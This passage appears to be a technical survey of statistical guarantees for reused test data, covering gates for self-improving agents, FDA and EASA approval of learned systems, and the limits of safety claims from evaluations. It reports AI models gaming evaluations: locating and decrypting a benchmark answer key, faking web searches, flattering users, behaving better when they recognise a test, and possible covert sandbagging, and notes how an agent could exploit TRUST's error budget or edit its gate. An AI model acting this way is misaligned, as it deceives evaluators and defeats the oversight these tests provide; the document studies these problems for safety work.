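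This limit applies to one candidate, so if an agent tests 200 worthless candidates, up to ten could be accepted on average. The limit also assumes that the bets are fair for a worthless candidate, which may be false if the agent designed the candidate using earlier results on the same tasks. ZayxShawn acknowledges both points and studies reuse through experiments. In experiments with a reused set of 40 problems and small language models, the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run when no real gain was available. On fresh problems, 72% to 100% of these changes were useless or harmful. PACE accepted almost none. In the Covertype experiment, a fixed-size version of the same idea, with a 5% test for each candidate, made seven false promotions out of 436.

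PACE can also miss real gains, however much data it has. It bets half its wealth each time, so its wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. The candidate with 604 wins in 1,000, which would pass REUSE in round 50, would probably fail PACE. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with the betting fraction in one of their simulations. Smaller stakes, or a mixture of stakes chosen beforehand, would fix it.

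**An assumed limit on reuse bias.** TRUST also uses bets, but it makes them harder to win on tasks that the gate has used before. The user sets the size of this correction, β. The guarantee holds if reuse raises a bad candidate's apparent performance by no more than β on average. REUSE needs no such number because it limits the effect of reuse by counting the histories. Unlike REUSE, TRUST lets the proposer see more than accept-or-reject decisions, but Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate β from data.

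The tests of TRUST covered question answering, reading comprehension and programming, with two language models and a pool of 200 validation examples. On average over the six combinations of task and model, 45.6% of the updates accepted by the keep-if-higher rule were no better than the system they replaced, against 2.8% for TRUST and about 1.1% for PACE. TRUST had the highest average gain, 24.8 points, against 23.6 for the keep-if-higher rule and 22.4 for PACE. In a test on one combination, the share of such updates under TRUST was 23% without the correction for reuse, 10% with β = 0.01 and zero with β = 0.03, so the unknown value of β matters.

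**A capacity limit.** Wang and colleagues require every accepted model to belong to a family chosen before anyone saw the validation data. The family must have a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. With enough data, the validation scores of all models in the family are simultaneously close to their population values, so the agent may see exact scores and test as often as it likes. The gate accepts an update only if its score improves by more than twice the margin of error plus a chosen amount τ, so each accepted update lowers the population risk by at least τ. If the risk starts at 20%, the best model in the family has a risk of 10% and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most ten updates.

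Ignoring constants, the margin is roughly √(K/n) for a VC dimension of K and n examples. For K = 1,000 and 10,000 examples, that is about 32 percentage points, so the method is useful only for very simple families, far simpler than large neural networks. Wang and colleagues also warn that the guarantee fails if the agent can edit the gate, because it could then raise its own capacity limit, which is the only thing that makes the validation score reliable. Wu and colleagues likewise keep the evaluator, the test data and the error accounts out of the agent's reach.

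### Any error or a proportion of errors

REUSE and the Statistical Gödel Machine control the *familywise error rate*, the chance of at least one false acceptance in a run. TRUST controls a version of the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of acceptances that are false. Suppose a run accepts 20 updates and each has an independent 5% chance of being bad. The expected share of bad updates is 5%, but the chance of at least one bad update is 64%. With a familywise limit of 5%, every accepted update would be good in at least 95% of runs.

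A limit on the proportion of bad updates makes sense when a team can easily detect and reverse them and the goal is the sum of many small gains. It is the wrong target if a single update could destroy data, expose users to a dangerous fault or disable later checks, because good updates do not compensate for such a failure.

The way TRUST spends its error budget makes the difference larger. The permitted error of a test is proportional to one plus the number of updates accepted so far. With a total budget of 30% over 30 rounds and no adjustment by the language model that helps to allocate it, the first test has an error level of 1%. After nine acceptances, the next test has a level of 10%, unless a separate cap applies. A series of harmless updates therefore makes it easier for a harmful one to pass under TRUST, whereas REUSE becomes stricter with each promotion. An agent that wanted a bad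 change accepted under TRUST could first submit trivial improvements.

With the settings that Gao and colleagues used, the guarantee is also weaker than the experimental results suggest. TRUST counts an update as bad only if it loses at least 10 points, and guarantees that such updates make up at most 30% of acceptances on average. The 2.8% in the experiments is a measured rate for all updates without a gain, and the theorem does not guarantee a rate close to that.

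Familywise control can cause a team to miss improvements. Gao and colleagues ran two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, and in 30 runs each, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three updates. Much of this problem comes from the small pool. With 200 tasks and 10% disagreement, the two systems differ on only about 20 tasks. Under REUSE with one candidate per round, the candidate would have to win 16 of the 20 in the first round. In round 50, after three promotions, it would fail even if it won all 20. Fair coin flips would produce that result about once in a million tries, but by then the rule allows a probability of only about 3 in 100 billion. A team with so little data cannot have both strict control and steady progress, and rejecting an update can do harm if it would have repaired a dangerous fault.

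The familywise limit also treats useless and harmful updates alike. In four simulated settings, Wu and colleagues found that their gate accepted a non-improving update in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for a plain 5% test of each candidate. At least 98.7% of this reduction came from runs whose only errors were accepting updates with no effect. Harmful acceptances were already very rare under the plain test. In one setting, the stricter gate also accepted fewer useful updates, 5.0 per run instead of 5.4, and used about 20% more data.

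A team that fears a single bad update could apply the familywise limit to harm alone. It would choose a measure of harm and a tolerance, and reject any candidate unless the data rule out a loss larger than the tolerance. The union bound over histories applies equally to this error. Under Sun and colleagues' bound for graded scores, with 10,000 tasks and a tolerance of 1.1 points, a harmless update that changes the outcome on 1% of tasks would have about an even chance of passing in round 50 after three promotions. If the update changed 10% of outcomes, the tolerance would have to be about 2.6 points for the same chance. Small tolerated losses can add up over many updates, so the team should also compare each candidate with the original system, whose performance is fixed.

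## Reused test data in medical-device and aviation approval

A company that uses ease.ml/ci or REUSE decides for itself whether the evidence for an update is good enough, whereas a public authority makes that decision for medical devices and aircraft. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have had to consider what happens when a developer tests several versions of a learned system on the same data.

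### Why manufacturers want to reuse medical test data

A medical test set needs a trustworthy diagnosis for every patient, which can be slow and expensive to get. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes two examples. The maker of ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had neuroradiologists read the test images. GRAIL's blood test for cancer is harder to check, because the right answer is whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within the next 30 months. Meanwhile, a manufacturer may have a new version every month, trained on more patients than the last.

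The test sets are also small. With 500 patients, the 95% margin for the accuracy of one model chosen beforehand is 6.1 percentage points. If the manufacturer tests 15 versions on the same patients and gets only a yes or no each time, counting the possible transcripts gives a margin of 11.9 points. Few updates to a medical device improve its accuracy by that much.

### Adding noise to the area under the ROC curve

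Medical researchers often report the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect model gives 100%. *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) simulated developers who kept retraining a classifier and checking it on one test set. The classifiers overfitted even when the developers saw only a single overall score. Thresholdout, which adds noise to the comparison between training and holdout results, greatly reduced the overfitting but made the reported scores slightly less certain. *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) developed the AUC version of Thresholdout.

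AUC is harder to protect with noise than accuracy. Suppose 50 of the 500 patients are ill. Replacing one patient changes the accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but replacing one ill patient with another can change the AUC by up to 2 points, because each ill patient is in one fiftieth of the ill–healthy pairs that AUC compares. The same degree of privacy therefore takes ten times as much noise. For an ε of 0.1 per answer, the noise would average 2 points for accuracy and 20 points for AUC, which would hide any plausible difference between two versions. Thresholdout helps by using privacy budget only when the training and test results differ by more than a threshold, but one ill patient can still change the AUC by up to 2 points.

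Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that methods of this kind need test sets too large for many applications, or very large amounts of noise. Gossmann and Sahiner, two of the researchers behind the AUC work, co-wrote the paper.

### Bio-creep

A series of approved updates can go wrong even when no test data is reused. In drug trials, a *non-inferiority* test checks that a new treatment is not worse than the current one by more than a tolerated amount. If each new drug is compared only with the last, every drug can pass its test and the final one can still be much worse than the first. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon asked whether it would also happen to medical software, which a manufacturer can change far more quickly than a drug.

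The researchers measured each simulated device's *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than 5 points on either measure and improved at least one. They compared several approval policies, over 50 runs each. In the first scenario, every proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. Each update was acceptable by itself, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second scenario, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In the third, every proposal was 4 points better than the current version.

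| What a new version must be compared with | Worsening proposals: final sensitivity | Rising and falling proposals: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| The first approved version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

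Comparing each update only with the latest version let sensitivity fall by 7 points in the first scenario. Comparing only with the first version prevented this, but in the second scenario it let the device lose earlier improvements, since a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still match the original. A manufacturer who compares each update with the original therefore also needs to compare it with later versions. The last policy in the table does both and keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points below 0.2. In the third scenario it was slower to approve good updates, which lowered average sensitivity by about 2 points.

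The manufacturer regains some of its error allowance as old tests leave the window. Without a window, the allowance would shrink until almost nothing could pass, so the policy can't offer both a permanent guarantee and quick approvals. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the device thoroughly every few years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

Feng and colleagues also designed a policy that grants extra error allowance when the device improves, as TRUST does for self-improving agents. A company could exploit such a rule by alternating between two models that are each acceptable as a replacement for the other, so the policy grants the extra allowance only for a *benchmark*, a version shown to be better than the previous benchmark.

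These tests used patients whose data arrived after the manufacturer had proposed the version, so no information leaked from a reused holdout. Bio-creep occurs when tolerated losses add up, so even a perfect correction for reuse would not prevent it. The policies' guarantees hold only if the patient data come from the same distribution throughout. In a simulation where the ranking of the models kept changing, the policy with the error budget ended with a specificity of 63%, while the original version would have had 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem.

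### A tree of possible approval histories

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) let the manufacturer reuse one test set and tell it only whether each update was approved. Their proof counts the possible histories, as does the proof for REUSE, the later rule for self-improving agents. The first update is the root of a tree, and each answer leads to one of two possible next updates. With 15 updates, the tree contains 32,767 possible tests, of which the manufacturer runs only the 15 along one path.

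The simplest correction divides the allowed error equally among the tests in the tree. With a total of 10%, each test gets about 3 in a million, and an update has to beat its comparator by about 4.5 standard errors, compared with 1.3 for a single planned test at 10%.

Feng and colleagues make better use of the same 10% by *recycling* it. When the rule approves an update, it passes that test's share on to the tests that could follow, which REUSE does not do. This is allowed because the guarantee limits only the chance of at least one bad approval. A correct approval does not use up the test's share, and after a wrong one the run has already failed, so later mistakes do not weaken the guarantee.

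In the simulations, the next update received 80% of the recycled share. If the rule denied that update, the one after it received 80% of the remaining 20%, and so on. If an approved update had a share of 5%, the next test has a level of at least 4%. If updates keep failing, the two tests after that have levels of at least 0.8% and 0.16%. At these three levels, the required gains are 1.8, 2.4 and 2.9 standard errors, compared with 4.5 for equal shares.

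Two refinements use the fact that successive versions of a model make similar predictions. The first relaxes the thresholds during a run of denials after an approval, because testing several similar models raises the chance of a lucky pass less than testing unrelated ones. The second has the manufacturer write down in advance an exact plan for updating the model, such as refitting it every month on all the data so far. The rule evaluates the planned models without revealing their results. The more closely the real updates resemble the planned ones, the smaller the correction. If the manufacturer followed the plan exactly, the correction would be for about 15 tests instead of 32,767.

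In the first simulation, a developer tried to overfit a test set of 100 patients. The initial model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were bad. An uncorrected test at the 10% level approved at least one of them in 75% of the runs. By the end, it had certified an AUC gain of at least 2 points, although the AUC had fallen by 2.5 points on average. All the corrected rules kept the rate of bad approvals at or below 10%.

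In the second simulation, an honest developer kept refitting a model on new data and could submit up to 15 updates for evaluation on a test set of 800 patients. The rules differed mainly in how many updates they approved.

| Rule | Average number of approved updates |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling, adjusted for similar models in a run of denials | 5 |
| Recycling, with a plan written in advance | 5.5 |

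The final model had an average AUC of 80% with the last rule and 75% with equal shares. The rules ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, in an experiment on real intensive-care records. Its models predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, and its test set was 500 admissions.

The test in these experiments also avoided bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approvals, because each update had to beat the original model by a margin that rose by one AUC point after every approval. Although the test returns only one bit, each approval certifies a minimum gain that the manufacturer can report.

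Releasing only one bit per update is a strict condition for a medical device, because doctors have good reason to want figures such as ContaCT's published sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 89%. With 50 ill and 450 healthy patients, the pair of measures can take about 23,000 values. If the manufacturer learns both figures for five successive versions, counting transcripts gives a margin of 23 percentage points for accuracy, compared with 8.5 points for five yes/no answers. Feng and colleagues leave more detailed reports to future work and suggest differential privacy as a possible way to release them.

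### What the FDA asks for

The FDA used to approve only *locked* algorithms, which do not change after approval, and to review each later update separately. In a 2019 discussion paper, it proposed letting manufacturers include in the original application a list of expected changes and a protocol for making them safely. Feng and colleagues noted that the paper did not specify how such a protocol should test an update. Congress gave the idea a legal basis in 2022. The FDA can now authorise a *predetermined change control plan* with a device, which lets the manufacturer make the planned changes without a new submission.

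| FDA document or law | Date | Legal status | What it means for test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology | July 2012 | Guidance, not binding | Manufacturers may reuse test cases if they control access to them |
| Good machine learning practice, with the Canadian and British regulators | October 2021 | Guiding principles, not binding | Training data and test data should be independent |
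| Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | December 2022 | Federal law | The FDA may authorise planned changes in advance |
| Guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices | December 2024 | Final guidance, not binding | The plan should cover data management, retraining, evaluation and the release of updates |
| Guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices | January 2025 | Published as a draft for comment | Test data should be independent of development data |

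The 2012 guidance deals with reuse most directly. The FDA recommends that manufacturers draw test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time and limit how often they use any one case. The algorithm's developers should have no access to the cases and receive only summary results, and the manufacturer should log every access. These controls reduce leakage, and the log would make it possible to count the transcripts. But the FDA does not ask for this count, and summary results can carry many bits, as the example of sensitivity and specificity shows.

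None of these documents requires a bound that accounts for adaptive reuse, and none names such a bound as acceptable evidence. The methods are still at the research stage, although FDA staff wrote some of the research and the agency paid for the 2022 study. Feng and colleagues state that their paper does not represent the FDA's official views. A manufacturer could put a rule like theirs into a change control plan, and the FDA would have to judge it for that device.

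### Generalisation bounds for neural networks in aircraft

The European aviation regulator, EASA, examined generalisation bounds in "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks", two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. The first report, from March 2020, covers a landing aid that finds the runway in camera images. EASA described the report as a first major step towards *learning assurance*, its term for the evidence that a developer trained and tested a model properly.

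EASA later summarised the report's treatment of bounds in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024. Level 1 covers systems that assist a human, and Level 2 covers teams of humans and AI. The main example is a bound based on the VC dimension d, the measure of a model family's flexibility that the capacity gate also uses. With n training examples and a failure probability δ, the gap between the training error and the error in operation is less than

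√((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

As with the capacity gate, the developer can look at the data any number of times if they fixed the family beforehand and the examples are independent draws from the conditions of use. But the bound is very loose for neural networks. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a modern network, keeping the bound on the gap to one percentage point would require about 120 billion training examples. EASA, citing the first report, concludes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it does not rule out tighter bounds in the future.

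An alternative is a bound from a large test set, which does not depend on the model's complexity. Suppose that one model is tested once, and that the safety assessment tolerates a failure in one image out of 10,000. A model that fails more often has less than a 5% chance of getting 30,000 independent test images all right, so a perfect score gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is within the limit. This calculation requires independent images, so it does not hold for successive frames from one landing.

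Both parties noticed that reuse threatens this guarantee. The first report's description of the development process seemed to let developers use the test set while choosing a model. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) correct this in a footnote in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, writing that developers may evaluate several models on the test set but must control this carefully to avoid invalidating the guarantee. The footnote gives no method for doing so.

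EASA instead warns that if a model does badly on the test set and the developer then changes the data or the training, the test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new one. Transcript counting could reduce the amount of new test data needed. If the developer hears only "fail" until a model passes, as in the hybrid mode of ease.ml/ci, the union bound covers only as many models as there are attempts. For 20 attempts at the standard above, one set of about 60,000 images would be enough, while 20 fresh sets would take at least 600,000 in total.

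This saving is hard to obtain in aviation. Cima and colleagues include the study of failure cases in the test-set evaluation because the safety assessment needs them. A developer who sees which runways the model missed learns much more than whether it passed, so the calculation for 60,000 images no longer applies. A separate team could study the failures and tell the developers nothing about them, but the developers would then have to find the cause of each failure from other data.

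### What EASA's guidance requires

Several of the concept paper's numbered objectives for applicants concern test data. Applicants should divide the data into training, validation and test sets, and for safety-related uses the test set should share no examples with the other two. They should also provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and check them on the test set. EASA does not yet accept systems that continue to learn in operation, so the question of how to approve a stream of updates, which much of the medical research addresses, hardly arises.

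EASA asks for more than the FDA here, because it expects a generalisation bound as part of the evidence. But it does not require the bound to account for adaptive reuse, and its anticipated means of compliance include no bound that does. A calculation that counts the developer's attempts would fit the objective, since EASA accepts test-set bounds in principle, but an applicant would have to persuade the agency that it does.

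The concept paper is not binding law, and EASA states in the paper that it is not definitive guidance. It can still affect individual projects, because EASA may refer to it in the conditions it sets for a particular certification. The two reports with Daedalean have less force, and the second carries a disclaimer that it is not binding advice and should not create expectations about future approval.

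EASA is turning this framework into formal rules in two steps. The first covers trustworthiness in general, and the second adapts the rules to each area of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. The agency opened a public consultation on its first proposal in November 2025. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, published in February 2026, still described the framework as under development.

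## From a generalisation bound to a safety claim

Regulators want to know how often a medical device or an aircraft system will cause harm. A generalisation bound limits only the gap between a holdout score and the population average. A developer who offers the bound as evidence of safety has to add several assumptions. The full argument has seven premises:

1. The holdout is a random sample of the conditions of use.
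2. It was independent of everything that shaped the system before testing began.
3. Everything the developers learned about it afterwards passed through the counted channel.
4. The developers fixed the rules and budgets in advance.
5. The measured loss captures the harm.
6. The system behaves in use as it does under test.
7. The bound is tight enough for the risk.

The conclusion is that, with a stated confidence, the harm rate in use is below a stated level.

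Premises 2, 3 and 4 make the bound valid for the population. Premises 1, 5 and 6 connect that population to what happens in use, and the confidence level does not cover them. A 95% guarantee accounts only for the risk of an unlucky draw of holdout examples. If an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the premises is false, the probability that the claim is wrong may be up to 15%, and extra trials can reduce only the 5% that comes from the draw.

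### Use that differs from the holdout

People find new uses for a system after its release. Suppose the holdout supports a harm rate of at most 0.17%, and 1% of real use is of a kind the holdout could not contain. All of those new cases might go wrong, so the limit rises to 1.17%. A developer may be able to defend a milder assumption, that no situation is more than c times as common in use as in the population behind the holdout. The harm rate in use is then at most c times the rate in that population, so with c = 3 the limit would be about 0.5%.

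Drawing the holdout from real use makes the difference smaller. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations and compared the rates.

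The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst one for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product. If the two had matched exactly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The conditions of use therefore include the tools and software around a model as well as what users ask it.

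A developer can multiply the limit by a factor taken from past forecast errors. The 0.17% becomes 0.42% with a factor of 2.5 and 3.5% with a factor of 21. But nobody has proved that the next error will be within the same factor. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when models gain new ways to act. Their sample of ChatGPT traffic excluded business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files.

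The trials must also be independent, so ten closely related messages from each of 1,000 users may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials.

### What shaped the system before the test

Language models are trained on huge amounts of internet text, which may include published test scenarios and discussions of the right responses. A model that has learned the expected response to a scenario may pass the test and still behave badly in similar situations. This contamination can make a system look safer than it is.

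OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says it built a new version, "ExploitBench (June–August 2026)", because of concerns that exposure to old vulnerabilities had contaminated the results. Testing on new examples is the best way to address this concern, but the examples stay new only until a developer trains the next model on text from those months.

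A developer's own training can also contaminate a test. In a change log to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI later clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. An outside assessor needs this information for every test. Holdouts drawn from real use can be contaminated too. The conversations that Williams and colleagues sampled came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so a developer relying on these conversations should show that it kept them out of the new model's training data.

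### Information that bypasses the count

A transcript bound counts the answers that a mechanism returned, and it fails if the holdout's contents leak by another route. The tested system sometimes finds such a route itself. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes a case involving Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The model noticed that a question was unusually specific, suspected a benchmark and worked out which one it was. It then found the benchmark's code online, decrypted the answer key and checked the solution against other sources. A score obtained this way measures the model's skill at finding the key. Blocklists did not always stop the model.

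Staff can also carry information from tests into a model's development. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says that the company tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It also turns failures that auditors find into new fixed tests. Both practices help to improve the model, but they also let test results influence its development, so the developer needs a separate holdout for the final certificate.

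Even a short report can carry a lot of information. Suppose an engineer who has read the failures on a holdout of 10,000 trials sends the developers a 1,000-character summary. If a language model fixed beforehand could compress the text to one bit per character, the summary would count as 1,000 bits. An upper limit of 0.17% on the failure rate would then rise to about 7%.

Software and separate teams can enforce the channel. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* kept the holdout examples out of the agents' workspace and let agents reach them only through a program that returned the permitted answer. Sun and colleagues reveal REUSE's certified total improvement only to auditors, so that the proposer cannot learn from it. Software controls do not help if the instructions contain the secret, as when Gallego's task descriptions disclosed the unseen configuration.

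### Rules that changed during the test

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses and froze their predictions before looking at the production measurements reserved for the test. But they made the predictions with forecasting software that they had changed after GPT-5.4's release. One hypothesis was that their method would beat forecasts from an existing set of difficult prompts. The test of this hypothesis gave a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

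The test is still valid if nobody had seen any information about the results when the software changed. If results had influenced the choice between the old and new versions, a union bound over the two versions would have lowered the threshold to 0.025, and the hypothesis would have failed. An outsider has to trust the researchers' account of what they had seen. To answer this objection, a developer can give an outside party a dated copy of the plan and of every later version.

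### Harms that nobody scored

In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that its review did not prevent this because the company's own tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI believes that changes to the training had weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Flattery can raise users' approval, so approval was a poor measure of this harm. Testing the model with more users would have given a tighter bound on approval, but no bound on sycophancy.

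A developer can measure many known harms at once by defining the loss as 1 if any harm on a list occurs and 0 otherwise. A clean result on 10,000 trials then limits the combined rate of all the listed harms, however long the list. But if the grader catches only half of the harmful replies, the limit on the true rate doubles. Williams and colleagues point out that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less openly.

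The list cannot include a harm that nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before the release. They call this limited evidence because it covers a single, relatively common behaviour that they already knew about.

### Systems that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in the two. Developers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. Running more trials of the same kind does not help, because the model can tell that those are tests too.

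Models can tell conventional tests from real use almost perfectly. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from a test or a real user. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

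Recognising that they are being tested also influences what models do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each record from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the records scored 6 or more, meaning that the model's sense of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

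An experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2 suggests a large effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a programming task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line changed the previous model's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results, which peralice calls tentative, come from one task, picked because an earlier experiment had shown the most telling change there.

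If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, a developer can try to correct the measured limit on its harm rate. Suppose the model mistakes a share a of the trials for real use, and recognises dangerous and harmless trials equally often. The limit on the harm rate in use is then the measured limit divided by a. With the 43% recognition rate from the Mythos audit, a is 0.57, and a limit of 0.17% becomes 0.30%. With 99% recognition, it becomes 17%. If the model recognises mainly the dangerous trials, this correction is too small.

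But recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The test and real cases were only approximately matched.

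In that comparison, the test overstated the harm rate, which is the safer error. A later model that guesses the purpose correctly could make the same test understate it. OpenAI notes that models with better scores on the test tended to do better in real use. The test can therefore help a developer choose between models, but a safety claim depends on the rate itself.

Developers have tried three replies:

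- **More realistic tests.** When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as for real use. For programming agents, the researchers had a language model imitate the responses of tools. With access to the original code and records, the imitations fooled a GPT-5.4 judge 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that better models may spot inconsistencies that earlier ones missed.
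- **Suppressing the recognition.** Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic weakened one of the model's internal representations of being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The unmodified test had therefore probably understated the rate. The method works only for representations that researchers have found.
- **Leaving the results out.** According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not publish full results for one group of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often said that it was being tested. This avoids a misleading number but leaves no number for a safety claim.

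The effect may still be small for some models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal states appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that it will keep using other lines of argument alongside realistic tests.

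Tests of dangerous abilities have a further weakness. A low score counts as evidence of safety, so a model that deliberately underperformed, or *sandbagged*, would look harmless. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission in the GPT-6 Astra system card that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### A clean record of n trials

Suppose premises 1 to 6 hold and the final system causes no harm in any of the n holdout trials. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 trials and one planned test, but observing no harm supports a much tighter bound, as in the aviation example with 30,000 images.

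1. If a system's harm rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn).
2. N possible transcripts lead to at most N final systems, so the chance that any of these has a harm rate above p and still gets a clean record is at most N·exp(−pn).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives the limit:

harm rate ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

For one planned test, N is 1 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so 10,000 clean trials give an upper limit of 0.03% on the harm rate. After 20 free yes/no answers, N is 2²⁰, or about a million, so ln N adds 13.9 and the limit rises to about 0.17%. The table gives other cases at 95% confidence.

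| What the developers learned from the holdout before the clean result | Limit with 10,000 clean trials | Clean trials for a one-in-a-million claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03% | 3.0 million |
| Only "fail" for up to 19 earlier systems | 0.06% | 6.0 million |
| 20 free yes/no answers | 0.17% | 17 million |
| 100 free yes/no answers | 0.72% | 72 million |
| 100 scores rounded to whole percentages | 4.6% | 464 million |

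The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the claimed failure rate, and reusing the holdout multiplies it by a factor that doesn't depend on that rate. For 20 free yes/no answers, the factor is 5.6. Most of the difficulty of a one-in-a-million claim therefore comes from the rarity of the failures, and even a developer who never reused a holdout would need three million trials without a failure.

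One failure weakens the claim but does not invalidate it. For one planned test, it raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.0/n to 4.7/n. After 20 yes/no answers, it raises the limit from 16.9/n to 19.9/n. A developer who repairs the fault and repeats the same trials has received another answer from the holdout, which raises N.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. If all of them had been clean trials of a single system, they would have supported a limit of about 2.3 harms per million for one planned test. At that rate, a popular product with a billion conversations a year could still cause 2,300 harms. They also note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing it is less than 10%.

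One proposal is to test risky conversations more often and then correct for the distorted sample. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern dangerous subjects and the rest are harmless. If 10,000 trials drawn from that 1% are all harm-free, they bound the harm rate there at 0.03% and the overall rate at 3 in a million. Reaching the same overall bound with ordinary sampling would take a million harm-free trials. The smaller number is enough only if we know that the other 99% are harmless. If the only evidence for this is 10,000 harm-free trials of ordinary conversations, the overall bound goes back to about 0.03%.

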